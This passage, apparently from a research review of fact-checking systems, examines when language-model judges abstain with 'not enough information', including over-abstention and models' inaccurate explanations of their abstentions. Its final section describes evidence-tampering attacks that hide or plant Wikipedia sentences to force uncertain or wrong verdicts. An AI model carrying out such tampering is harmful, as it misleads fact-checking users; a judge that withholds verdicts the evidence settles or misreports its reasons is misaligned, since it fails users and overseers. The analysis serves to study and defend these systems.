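| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 23.5% | 54.1% | 7.3% | 38.6% | 0.42 |
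| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 13.0% | 75.4% | 5.2% | 19.4% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 15.8% | 72.0% | 5.8% | 22.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 12.0% | 79.2% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 0.43 |

(The wrong-answer and break-even columns follow by arithmetic from the accuracies and abstention rates in the paper.)

On average, the models abstained on 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. Every problem had a true-or-false answer, so an abstention could never count as correct, but Ling and colleagues present the fall as harm done by the option. Wrong answers also fell, from about 21% of the problems to 6%, and selective accuracy, the share of answered problems that the models got right, was about 91%.

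The last column gives the harm of an abstention, as a fraction of the harm of an error, at which the two versions do equally well. It stays between 0.40 and 0.45 in all six rows, although the abstention rates range from 15% to 69%. Including the uncertain option is therefore better in every row if an abstention does a tenth of the harm of an error, as in the earlier example of the human reviewer, while forcing an answer is better in every row if an abstention does half the harm.

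Ling and colleagues then reran the problems on which the models had abstained, without the "Unknown" option. The models got 66.1% of them right, against 50% expected from random guessing. So out of every 100 abstentions, about 34 had prevented an error and 66 had withheld a correct answer, though some of those answers would have been lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *α* of these problems and guesses at random on the rest. Its forced accuracy is then *α* + (1 − *α*)/2, which equals 0.661 when *α* is about 0.32. On this estimate, the models knew the answer in about 32 of every 100 abstentions and could only guess in the other 68, where they would be right half the time.

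However, dividing the problems into known and guessed ones is an assumption. A model that was 66% sure of its answer to every problem would get the same score without knowing any of the answers. Under Chow's rule, that model should abstain whenever *c* is below 0.34. The rerun therefore shows that the abstentions were mistakes, on average, only for users who think an abstention does more than about a third of the harm of an error.

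Forced accuracy on these problems varied widely around the average, from 52.5% to 83.4% across the six combinations of model and problem set, which puts the share of answers the models knew anywhere from 5% to 67%. Ling and colleagues call GPT-5.4-nano's result on FLD the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained on more problems (69.4%) than it had answered correctly when forced (61.9%). Their own formula suggests the opposite, since a forced accuracy of 61.9% corresponds to knowing about 24% of the answers and guessing the other 76%. Abstaining on 69% is therefore roughly what a model aware of its limits would do. When the model had to answer the problems it had declined, its score was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

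### Doubt or habit

A comparison with ordinary exam questions provides better evidence for a prompt artifact. Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a fifth option to four sets of multiple-choice questions, and average accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points. Without an option to abstain, GPT-5.4-nano got 50.6% of questions right on LogiQA, one of the four sets, and 84.2% on FOLIO. When it could abstain, it did so on only 5.6% of LogiQA questions but 22.2% of FOLIO questions. If abstention followed the risk of error, the model would have abstained more on LogiQA than on FOLIO.

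One possible reason is convention. In FLD and FOLIO as originally published, "Unknown" is the correct answer when the facts leave a conclusion open, whereas an exam question always has a best option. A model may have learned to expect "doesn't follow" in logic problems like these but not in exams. The abstentions would then be less arbitrary, but they would still depend on what the problem looks like as well as on how likely the model is to get it wrong. Fact-checking benchmarks with an NEI label are more like FOLIO than like an exam.

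The models abstained about as often whether the third choice was "Indeterminate", "I don't know" or a random word ("Triangular" or "Cerulean"). No random word changed the abstention rate by more than 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever its name. But in one output they quote, the model wrote that it could not determine the answer and would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The results show that renaming the option won't reduce abstention, but they don't rule out uncertainty as the reason for it.

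Repeating the test also didn't show whether the models chose "Unknown" out of doubt or habit. They chose it on all three repeats for 66.1% of the problems they had first declined, compared with the 8.2% expected if each repeat were an independent draw. (The forced accuracy was also 66.1%, by coincidence.) Random noise can't explain such consistency, but a bias toward "Unknown" and a real inability to solve the problem would explain it equally well. The models also abstained more often on proofs with more steps, as expected if difficulty matters, but the abstention rate could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps.

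Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because they weren't capable of solving the problem or because the problem was unanswerable. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases, and it was wrong each time because every problem had an answer. A fact-checking service therefore can't rely on a judge's note that "the available evidence is insufficient" to tell whether the search found no useful evidence or the judge failed to use good evidence.

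The researchers also used a separate classifier to check which label the models' written reasoning supported in the abstaining runs. It classified 40.6% of the reasoning as pointing to the correct label and 37.4% as pointing to the opposite one. The researchers acknowledge in the paper's appendix that this is indistinguishable from an even split. The claim that the models had the answer and suppressed it therefore depends on the forced rerun, which has the limits described above.

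It is uncertain how far this carries over to larger models. Ling and colleagues compared Gemma 4 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made the two smallest models abstain more often, but it made little difference at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

### Tests on factual and scientific claims

Yang's comparison on 95 claims is closer to real fact-checking but less informative as an experiment, because the abstaining system and the forced-choice baseline were different systems. Each made two errors, but the abstaining system also gave no verdict on six claims. It therefore missed at least four correct verdicts that the baseline gave, because the baseline could have been wrong on at most two of the six. Three of the six claims were true and three were false, so the abstentions weren't concentrated on either kind.

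Ninety-five claims are also too few. With two errors in 95, the baseline's true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 7%, and the range for the other system is almost the same. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take roughly 2,300 claims per group at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Even perfect use of the option could prevent only the baseline's two errors, so a test of whether abstention prevents errors needs claims that the forced system often gets wrong.

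Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, used much harder material and reached a more favourable conclusion: confidence-based abstention "substantially reduces risk at moderate coverage levels". Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true, and marks some of them as critical.
2. A smaller model scores how strongly each evidence sentence supports or contradicts each condition.
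3. Fixed rules turn those scores into a verdict. For a scientific claim, one contradicted critical condition gives "refuted", support for every critical condition gives "supported", and anything else gives NEI.
4. The system compares its confidence with a threshold and withholds the verdict if the confidence is too low. Confidence is the largest gap between the support score and the contradiction score for any critical condition.

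The system can therefore decline to decide either by returning NEI or by withholding its verdict. In the study's coverage figures, only a withheld verdict counts as an abstention. Abdaljalil and colleagues tried six language models for the first step on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, and PubMedQA, a dataset of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe. The table gives the share of returned answers that were wrong.

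| Dataset and model | 100% coverage | 90% coverage | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, range over six models | 59.5–60.5% | 54.9–56.1% | 49.6–50.6% |
| PubMedQA, Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| PubMedQA, DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| PubMedQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
| PubMedQA, Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
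| PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

On SciFact, withholding the least confident fifth of the answers (80% coverage) cut the error rate from about 60% to 50%. On PubMedQA, all six models had a higher error rate at 80% and 90% coverage than when they answered everything. With Flan-T5-large, about 35% of the answers withheld at 80% coverage were wrong, compared with 46% of those returned. Abdaljalil and colleagues write that abstaining often halves the risk. Neither dataset shows a reduction close to that at 80% coverage, so any halving must occur at lower coverage, where the system leaves more than a fifth of the questions unanswered.

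Even the SciFact improvement is doubtful, because the scores look as if every reference label in the test was NEI. The paper reports both accuracy and macro-F1, which averages a separate score for each of the three labels. If NEI were the only reference label, a system with accuracy *a* would score 2*a*/(1 + *a*) on NEI and zero on the other two, for an average of 2*a*/(3(1 + *a*)). An accuracy of 0.405 would then give a macro-F1 of 0.192, and an accuracy of 0.395 would give 0.189. The paper reports these values for Mistral Large and GPT-5.2, respectively.

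Two further tests in the paper fit the same explanation. With the evidence check switched off, the system always gave its noncommittal answer and scored 100% accuracy on SciFact. When it had to decide every claim, it scored 0%. Abdaljalil and colleagues call the first result degenerate and warn against treating it as good reasoning, but interpret the second as proof that abstention is essential. SciFact also contains supported and refuted claims, so a fault in loading the labels is one possible cause. If all the labels were NEI, a forced choice could not have scored above zero, and the SciFact results cannot show what abstaining does on claims that have a true-or-false answer.

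PubMedQA doesn't have this problem, and the forced version did about as well on it as the full one. Forcing a verdict changed accuracy from 35% to 34% with GPT-5.2 and from 37.5% to 39.5% with Mistral Large. But the underlying judgments were poor. The version without an evidence check appears to have answered "maybe" every time and scored 17.5%, which implies that the reference answer was "yes" or "no" for the other 82.5% of questions. If the forced version could no longer answer "maybe", it was right on about 41% of those questions with GPT-5.2 and 48% with Mistral Large, which is worse than random guessing. Withholding the least confident answers didn't help, because the system's confidence didn't distinguish its better answers from its worse ones.

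### Why scores from different verdict sets don't compare

A longer list of verdicts lowers accuracy even if the judge understands the evidence just as well. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) had four Llama 3 models rate 17,856 claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, using evidence from a web search. They used five labels, from "true" to "false", then merged these into three and into two. The best model's micro-F1, a score close to accuracy here, fell from 0.747 with two labels to 0.405 with five.

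| Labels | Best model | Guessing | Best model ÷ guessing | Share of the gap between guessing and a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.747 | 0.501 | 1.5 | 49% |
| Three | 0.589 | 0.371 | 1.6 | 35% |
| Five | 0.405 | 0.213 | 1.9 | 24% |

The guessing column matches the score a system would get by picking labels at random, each as often as it occurs in the data. Guessing correctly gets harder as the list of labels grows, so some of the fall in scores is not due to the model. There is no single correct way to adjust for this. The five-label result is the best of the three when divided by the guessing score, but the worst when measured as a share of the possible improvement over guessing.

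The reference answers also change with the number of labels. With two labels, Sahitaj and colleagues counted "half true" claims as mostly true. The scoring changes too, since a model that calls a false claim "mostly false" makes an error with five labels but not with two. A fairer comparison would merge the five-label verdicts into the same two categories and compare them with the verdicts from the two-label run. Even this would not test an uncertain option, because "half true" is a verdict about the claim. PolitiFact uses it for a statement that is partly accurate but leaves out important details, and a fact-checker can be sure that it applies.

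Changing the answer options often changes the question too. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when a story character has good reason to change her mind. In one story, Noor thinks her cappuccino contains oat milk. Tasting almond in the foam is a good reason to think otherwise, but noticing a carton of almond milk nearby isn't. In one task, the model answers yes or no to whether the new clue justifies a change of belief. In another, it chooses what the character now believes from multiple-choice answers that include a plausible wrong belief and an uncertainty option.

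Of the 18 models that Chan and colleagues tested, 17 scored lower on the second task. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, fell from 82.5% to 61.0%. Three graduate students scored about 94% on both tasks, so the longer list doesn't necessarily lower the score of someone who understands the story. But the second task also requires working out the new belief and rejecting a tempting alternative, so the drop can't be attributed to the uncertainty option. Chan and colleagues found that the models often treated a striking clue as sufficient when it wasn't, which resembles over-commitment in fact-checking.

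The mix of reference labels can determine whether a forced choice or a three-way set scores higher. Besides the 1,000 problems with definite answers, Ling and colleagues tested 600 for which "Unknown" was correct. The models chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of these, whereas a forced choice would have got them all wrong. The following table applies the models' average results to the label shares of two fact-checking benchmarks. It illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict results for real claims.

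| Share of items whose correct answer is "uncertain" | Accuracy, forced choice | Accuracy, with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the main experiment) | 79% | 60% |
| 12.5% (as in AVeriTeC) | 69% | 63% |
| 33.3% (as in FEVER) | 53% | 68% |

The two versions score the same when about 19% of the items are uncertain. The same models, with the same behavior, would therefore appear to do worse with the option on one benchmark and better with it on the other.

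Switching to selective accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because the system's own abstentions then determine which claims count. Ling and colleagues' models reached 91% accuracy with "Unknown" on the two thirds of problems they answered, compared with 79% without it on all the problems. Much of the difference may come from leaving out the hard problems. To test whether the option improved the answers themselves, one would compare the two runs on the problems that the models answered in both.

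In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested whether adding an option changes a model's preference between the existing ones. They used Jev, a commercial model that gives each option a probability. Jev classified bank customers' messages, other user requests and news stories, first with only the correct label and its strongest rival, then with a third label added. If Jev assessed each label separately, the odds between the original two would stay the same, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

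Every kind of added label changed the odds. In the two main datasets, the typical shift in log-odds was between 0.20 and 0.52, after allowing for differences between identical calls. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, produced a shift of 0.20 or more. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer produced the largest shifts. A downward shift of 0.5 lowers a probability of 0.90 to about 0.85, so a verdict could fall below a system's threshold only because the list of options had changed.

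Rajput and colleagues also tried asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. This almost eliminated the shifts, but picking the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than offering the whole list. The effect may differ in size for a judge reading evidence, because none of the added labels meant "uncertain" and Jev is one model doing a simpler job than fact-checking.

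The logic experiment may show a similar effect. If the models could correctly decide 66.1% of the problems they had answered "Unknown", adding that option should have lowered accuracy by about 23 points, but it lowered it by only about 20. Either the models did slightly better on the problems they still decided, or their answers varied between runs. In both cases, deleting the "Unknown" answers from a three-way run doesn't reproduce how the same model would answer under a forced choice.

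## Studies that trace where an uncertain verdict comes from

The forced rerun by Ling and colleagues showed how often a model could have answered instead of abstaining. It could not show which part of a complete fact-checking system causes an abstention, because their models had no search and no software checking their answers. The search may miss the evidence, the judge may read the evidence and decline to decide, or a later check may replace the judge's verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* separates these cases by saving what each component passed to the next.

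### From the evidence store to the final verdict

The researchers took 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. The datasets record the evidence behind the label for 228 of these 293 claims, so the researchers could check whether that evidence was in the store, among the passages the search returned, and in the packet of up to eight passages that the judge usually read. The judge was Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, a small language model that anyone can download.

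They began by making the search very easy. The store for FEVER held only 46 passages and the one for FEVER 2.0 held 52, all taken from the annotators' evidence. Each AVeriTeC claim had its own store, containing the annotators' questions and answers about that claim. The judge received the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims, so nearly all the remaining mistakes must have arisen after the search.

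Even so, 34 of the 215 claims with a true-or-false label ended as NEI, an over-abstention rate of 16%. For 33 of the 34, the packet contained the complete annotated evidence. The judge answered NEI on 15 of those 33 claims. On the other 18, it answered "supported" or "refuted" (16 claims) or "conflicting evidence" (two claims), and the system's validation rules changed the answer to NEI. Anyone who compared only the final verdicts with the labels would wrongly attribute all 33 to a cautious judge.

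The researchers tried versions in which the model asked follow-up questions or chose its own searches. These used two to nine times as many model calls but did not consistently improve accuracy, because the evidence was already in the packet.

### Rules that overrule the judge

The judge gives a verdict, marks each passage as supporting or refuting the claim, and estimates how much of the claim the evidence covers. If the verdict fails any of four rules, it becomes "not enough information" (NEI). The change is harmful if the original verdict matched the reference label, beneficial if NEI matches it, and neutral if neither does.

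| Rule | What it requires | Changed to NEI | Harmful | Beneficial | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | For "supported" or "refuted", at least one passage that the judge marked the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | For "supported", a report from the judge that the evidence covers the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | "Conflicting evidence" when, and only when, the judge marked passages on both sides | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
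| Attribution review | For claims about what somebody said, a second model call that confirms the speaker, the statement and the time | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

One FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the annotated sentence, which states that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge marked this passage as refuting the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted. But it entered "supported" in the verdict field, possibly because of the claim's negative wording. Since no passage was marked as supporting the claim, the stance rule changed the verdict to NEI.

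The same contradiction occurred in five of the 33 cases. In all five, the claim was false, the reasoning was right and the verdict field was wrong, so a rule that corrected the verdict instead of withholding it would have got them all right. Abstaining in the Labor Day case still prevented the system from telling a reader that Labor Day cannot honour workers. The study classifies that abstention as neutral because accuracy counts both an abstention and a wrong verdict as wrong.

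The rules hurt accuracy most on AVeriTeC, where they reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65. A system that always answered "refuted" would have got 66 right, because two thirds of those claims are false. With the rules, the number of correct verdicts rose from 80 to 81 on FEVER and stayed at 69 on FEVER 2.0.

Most of the loss came from the attribution review, which starts whenever a claim contains a word from a crude list of reporting words. One claim was that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by 11 March 2020. The judge correctly refuted it from a passage stating that there were no confirmed cases on that date, but the word "declared" triggered the review, which withheld the verdict. Another claim, that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", was sent to review because the software treated "states" as a verb.

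The rules look better if an abstention does less harm than an error. The stance rule and the attribution review apply only to decisive verdicts, and together they withheld 19, of which ten were right and nine wrong. Two of the wrong ones were on claims labelled NEI, where abstaining does no harm. If *c* is again the harm of an abstention as a fraction of the harm of an error, withholding all 19 did at most as much harm as 17*c* errors, while issuing them would have meant nine errors. The two rules together were therefore worthwhile if *c* was below about 0.53. Separately, the stance rule was worthwhile if *c* was below 0.75, and the attribution review only if *c* was below about a third.

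These counts are small and could easily have come out differently. When the researchers sent the judge the same 293 requests again, its verdict changed on 20. They had also used all the claims while developing the system, and had read its errors on some of them. The loss on AVeriTeC recurred in all 13 comparable versions of the search, at six to nine correct verdicts each time, but those versions shared the same claims and often the same packets. The researchers recommend recording the verdict before and after validation, which makes a faulty rule visible. They do not recommend removing the rules, because a verdict that cannot be traced to a passage is of little use to a reader.

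### Ten judges and the same packets

The researchers gave ten judges identical packets for 293 claims to see whether the abstentions were specific to one small model. Of these claims, 215 had a true-or-false label, and the table shows how many of those ended as NEI.

| Judge | Parameters (billions) | Ended as NEI | Share | Of these, changed by a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 | 17 | 8% | 10 |
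| Phi-4 | 14 | 60 | 28% | 5 |
| gpt-oss | 20 | 43 | 20% | 4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 | 44 | 20% | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 27 | 37 | 17% | 10 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 | 82 | 38% | 3 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 | 75 | 35% | 21 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 50 | 23% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 40 | 19% | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 122 | 28 | 13% | 8 |

Over-abstention did not fall steadily as the judge models got larger. The smallest judge had the lowest rate and the largest had the second lowest, while two 30-billion-parameter models had the highest rates. For every judge except the smallest, most of the abstentions came from the judge itself.

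With the rules, the smallest judge got four more verdicts right, but Muse Glimmer got 15 fewer right because it often returned "supported" along with a report that the evidence covered too little of the claim. The coverage rule, which had never applied in the main test, changed 15 of Muse Glimmer's verdicts. Contradictions like the one about Labor Day occurred with eight of the ten judges, so using a larger model does not necessarily prevent them.

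The researchers did not check whether these packets contained the complete evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been right. At least seven of the ten judges abstained on the same 26 claims. The judges may have shared a weakness, but the packets for those claims may also have been inadequate, or the labels doubtful.

The smallest judge over-abstained on 17 claims in this comparison and on 34 in the main test, although the claims were the same. This comparison used an earlier prompt, left out the attribution review, and took its packets from a slightly different search. Because a model's over-abstentions can double between two versions of one system, it is risky to treat the differences in the table as fixed traits of the models.

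### More pages, fewer uncertain verdicts

The same system made the opposite error when the researchers replaced the small stores for FEVER and FEVER 2.0 with all of Wikipedia, about 5.4 million pages. With the small stores, the judge correctly answered NEI on 24 of the 34 FEVER claims with that label and on 25 of the 31 from FEVER 2.0. With all of Wikipedia, it did so on only 6 of 34 and 8 of 31. Three of the 51 errors were technical failures. In the other 48, the judge answered "supported" or "refuted", which raised the over-commitment rate from 23% to 74%.

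With either store, the system correctly judged 101 of the 128 claims labelled true or false. Nearly all the drop in accuracy came from claims that should have been judged uncertain, and the contents of the small stores may help explain why. They had nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 NEI claims. For the other 26, they held sentences that annotators had selected for a closely related claim.

| What the search could find | NEI claims answered correctly |
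|---|---|
| Small store, nothing on the subject | 38 of 39 |
| Small store, sentences for a related claim | 11 of 26 |
| All of Wikipedia | 14 of 65 |

The judge recognized empty results almost perfectly, but usually gave a decisive verdict when it received relevant text. The pattern held on 714 previously unused claims, where the system answered 67 of the 238 NEI claims correctly (28%).

Some of the additional verdicts may have been justified. The researchers did not read the 48 cases to see whether the passages settled the claims, so these verdicts disagree with FEVER's labels but may not all be false. However, FEVER's annotators could also look beyond the first pages they saw, so a larger store alone does not make their labels wrong.

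Letting the model direct its own searches raised the score on the NEI claims among the 714 from 67 of 238 to 90. But the packets it assembled held the complete evidence for only 233 of the 488 claims that had any, compared with 309 after a single search. At least part of the improvement may have come from giving the judge less to read.

### How benchmark builders make NEI examples

The gap between 38 of 39 and 14 of 65 suggests that a score on NEI claims depends heavily on what the packet contains. Qiu and colleagues tested this by changing only the evidence attached to such claims. To create an NEI example, a benchmark builder has to pair a claim with evidence that does not settle it. The builder can use a short placeholder instead of evidence, attach a passage about something else, or find a passage that shares many words with the claim but leaves it unresolved.

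Qiu and colleagues built five versions of a SciFact test set that differed in how they made the NEI packets. Each version had 76 supported claims, 40 refuted claims and 61 NEI claims. They then trained a model on one kind of packet and tested it on another. They used three text classifiers, all much smaller than today's chatbots, and trained each five times from different random starting points.

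Classifiers trained with placeholders had an F1 score of 1.000 for "not enough information" (NEI) on placeholder tests. F1 combines how many NEI claims a model finds with how often its NEI answers are right. The classifiers scored 0.000 on related but insufficient evidence in all 15 training runs. They had learned to recognize a missing passage and never answered NEI when given a relevant one.

Related passages can happen to support or refute a claim, so two annotators checked 250 of them. They judged 223 (89.2%) insufficient, 14 supporting and 13 refuting. An unchecked benchmark built this way would therefore penalize some correct verdicts as over-commitment. The researchers set aside 54 difficult examples from the confirmed ones for testing. The table shows how many of these the DeBERTa classifier recognized as insufficient after different kinds of training.

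| NEI packets used in training | Share of the 54 recognized |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0% |
| Sentences from predictable positions in a document | 0% |
| Passages about something else | 22% |
| Passages sharing many words with the claim | 69% |
| Other text from a paper cited for the claim | 68% |
| All five kinds | 92% |

With only 54 examples, the true recognition rate after placeholder training could be as high as about 7%, but the differences between the easy and difficult packets are far too large to be due to chance.

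A language model can acquire the same weakness. Without extra training, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 96% of the difficult examples, partly because it answered NEI too often (45% of the time on test sets where about 34% of claims had that label). After training on placeholder examples, it recognized 1%. Training on all five kinds of examples brought this back to 86% and kept the overall share of NEI answers close to the correct one, so the model was better at telling the three labels apart than it was before the extra training.

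An overall NEI score is an average over whatever kinds of packets the benchmark contains. If 80% of a benchmark's NEI claims came with an empty packet, a model that could only recognize empty packets would still identify 80% of those claims. The evidence-tracing study shows a similar effect in a complete system whose judge had not been trained on placeholders for the test. On the same 65 claims, the same model would have scored 75% with the small stores and 22% with all of Wikipedia.

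Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting NEI results separately for each kind of packet, along with the lowest score and the share of insufficient packets that the model treats as support. Most of their evidence comes from scientific claims. Smaller tests on FEVER and on HoVer, a dataset of claims that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, gave the same results, 1.000 and 0.000, but the researchers did not repeat the full experiment or the human checks on these datasets.

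### Judges that decide without the evidence

A direct way to test for over-commitment is to remove the evidence and see whether the judge still decides. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), from the same group as the evidence-tracing study, did this with 300 AVeriTeC claims. They built two packets of equal size for each claim, one that included the annotators' evidence and one made only of passages written for other claims. The substitute passages shared vocabulary with the claim, but the researchers excluded any written for nearly identical claims.

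Given substitute passages instead of the annotated evidence, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge still labeled 43 of the 300 claims "supported" or "refuted", and a 27-billion-parameter one labeled 21. These verdicts matched the reference label in 27 cases (63%) for the smaller model and 17 (81%) for the larger, whereas random guessing between the two labels would have matched it 35% of the time. The judges may have used remembered knowledge, although the prompt told them not to, and some of the substitute passages may have been relevant by chance. The researchers therefore do not count every decision as an error.

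Even when correct, such a verdict is a problem for a system that shows readers its evidence, because the passages may have nothing to do with the answer. Requiring a quotation doesn't solve this. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which two model calls propose quotations for or against the claim, a third assesses what each quotation proves, and ordinary code derives the verdict. With the 9-billion-parameter model in every role, the procedure decided 38 claims without the annotated evidence.

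One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated news story mentioned a prank website called React 365. The procedure quoted the passage, concluded that the vegan claim came from a prank website and returned "refuted". The quotation was genuine, so it passed the software's check. Both single judges abstained on the same packet.

The larger judge's restraint may look like better judgement, but it also decided less often when the evidence was there.

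| Judge | Decided with the evidence | Decided without it | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 203 of 300 | 43 of 300 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters | 146 of 300 | 21 of 300 | 12.6 |

(The first column includes verdicts of "conflicting evidence", which the study counts as decisions.)

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the odds of deciding with the evidence divided by the odds of deciding without it. This ratio is almost the same for both judges, so by this measure the larger model was no better at detecting whether the evidence was present. It decided less often in general, which fits the researchers' interpretation that their models moved along a single scale from deciding often to deciding rarely.

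Joren and colleagues found the opposite in question answering, so this is not a general effect of model size. Pavlíček and colleagues also developed their prompt with the smaller model and switched off extended reasoning in both, so a different setup might change the order of the two models.

### Whose standard of proof

With the evidence in the packet, the 9-billion-parameter judge got 186 of the 300 claims right and the 27-billion-parameter judge got 156. One claim said that two named men had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet contained a report of a pair who had received that sentence for that act, but did not name them. The smaller judge described the missing names as a minor gap and labelled the claim "supported", as the annotators had. The larger judge labelled it NEI because nothing connected the names to the event.

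The prompt told both judges to answer "supported" only if the passages established the whole claim. The larger judge followed that instruction more literally and lost a point as a result. Whether it was worse overall depends on *c*, the penalty for abstaining relative to that for a wrong decision. The larger judge made 28 wrong decisions and 113 mistaken abstentions, while the smaller judge made 50 and 60. With 22 fewer wrong decisions but 53 more mistaken abstentions, the larger judge is better if *c* is below about 0.42. That threshold could be somewhat higher, because the count treats an NEI answer to a claim labelled "conflicting" as a mistake.

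The larger judge was stricter almost exclusively on true claims. It confirmed 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 72 for the smaller one, but the two refuted almost the same number of false claims, 73 and 74 out of 105. The prompt helps explain this, because under its rules the judge needs evidence for every part of a claim to support it, but a contradiction of any one part to refute it. A service that only warns readers about false claims would catch almost as many with the stricter judge, but one that also confirms true claims would confirm far fewer.

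In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the judge itself abstained on 15 claims. On a few of them, it failed to use evidence that met any reasonable standard of proof. One AVeriTeC claim stated a percentage, and the packet held the two counts needed to calculate it, but the judge did not divide one by the other. In two FEVER 2.0 claims, it did not connect the odd phrase "started living" with a date of birth.

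Other cases depend on which inferences a fact-checker may make. One claim was that the film *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is horror, and the passage described it as science fiction. FEVER labels the claim "refuted", but the judge chose NEI. By the logic of FEVER's own guidelines, the judge's verdict is easier to defend, because a film can belong to both genres, just as Shakira could be both Colombian and Canadian.

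The judge's NEI verdicts are harder to defend on four AVeriTeC claims whose packets showed that the story had started on a satirical or fabricated news site. It answered NEI because the passages did not discuss the alleged event. A human fact-checker would normally call such a story false, because there is no reason to believe a story whose only known source made it up. Requiring a direct denial would leave many invented stories unrefuted, since people rarely publish reports that an invented event did not happen.

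Claude, a language model, sorted these 15 cases into types, and no human independently checked the sorting, so the counts are only a rough guide. The types are still useful for separating errors from policy choices. A judge that abstains when the evidence settles the claim under the service's own standard has made an error. But if the verdict needs an inference that the standard doesn't allow, the abstention follows a policy, and the people running the service should decide whether they want that policy. They can't use Chow's rule to decide, because the probability that a claim is true depends on which inferences the judge may draw.

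People can apply a common standard fairly consistently. Qiu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on whether the evidence was really insufficient in 94.8% of the 250 packets. Part of that agreement arose because most packets were insufficient, but it remained substantial after correcting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect). When both considered a packet insufficient, they agreed only 54.9% of the time on the type of insufficiency, such as whether the passage gave part of the necessary evidence or merely covered the same topic.

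In the systems described here, the annotators applied one standard of sufficient evidence when they labelled the claims, and the prompt's writers set another. The attribution review adds a third, under which only an explicit denial can refute a claim about what somebody said. Pavlíček and colleagues suggest recording the standard with the labels. Without that record, the larger judge's answer about the bacon attack counts as an error in AVeriTeC, even though it followed the prompt.

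## Attacks that end in an uncertain verdict

The abstentions described so far were accidental, caused by search, judgement or software. An attacker can also cause one deliberately, and the log-odds example suggested that this takes less effort than forcing a wrong true-or-false verdict. A drop in accuracy can't confirm this, because accuracy counts both a mistaken "not enough information" (NEI) and a wrong true-or-false verdict as errors. Testing it requires knowing what the attacker could change and how the verdicts were distributed before and after the attack.

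### Hiding the evidence

*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) gives a detailed breakdown of attacks on several fact-checking systems, tested on FEVER claims. At the time, the judge in such a system was usually a small text classifier. The attacker could tamper with the Wikipedia text that the system searched, but not with the judge. Such an attacker can hide evidence by altering the sentences that settle a claim until the search misses them or they no longer contain the deciding fact. The attacker can also plant evidence by adding sentences that agree with a false claim. In these tests, the attacker changed or added at most five sentences per claim.

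| What the attacker did | Supported claims judged correctly | Refuted claims judged correctly | Changed verdicts that became NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.0% | 71.2% | – |
| Hid evidence: swapped words for near-synonyms | 68.9% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| Hid evidence: swapped words to fit the context | 50.7% | 59.7% | 69.3% |
| Hid evidence: paraphrased the key fact away | 51.0% | 54.3% | 83.8% |
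| Hid evidence: substituted a generated sentence | 29.9% | 46.8% | 87.9% |
| Hid evidence: invisible character changes, strongest version | 25.9% | 42.6% | 90.1% |
| Planted evidence: rewrote sentences to agree with the claim | – | 38.4% | 1.8% |
| Planted evidence: generated new supporting sentences | – | 42.0% | 3.8% |

(The paper calls the last column a ratio of predictions. It fits the accuracies only as a share of the predictions that changed.)

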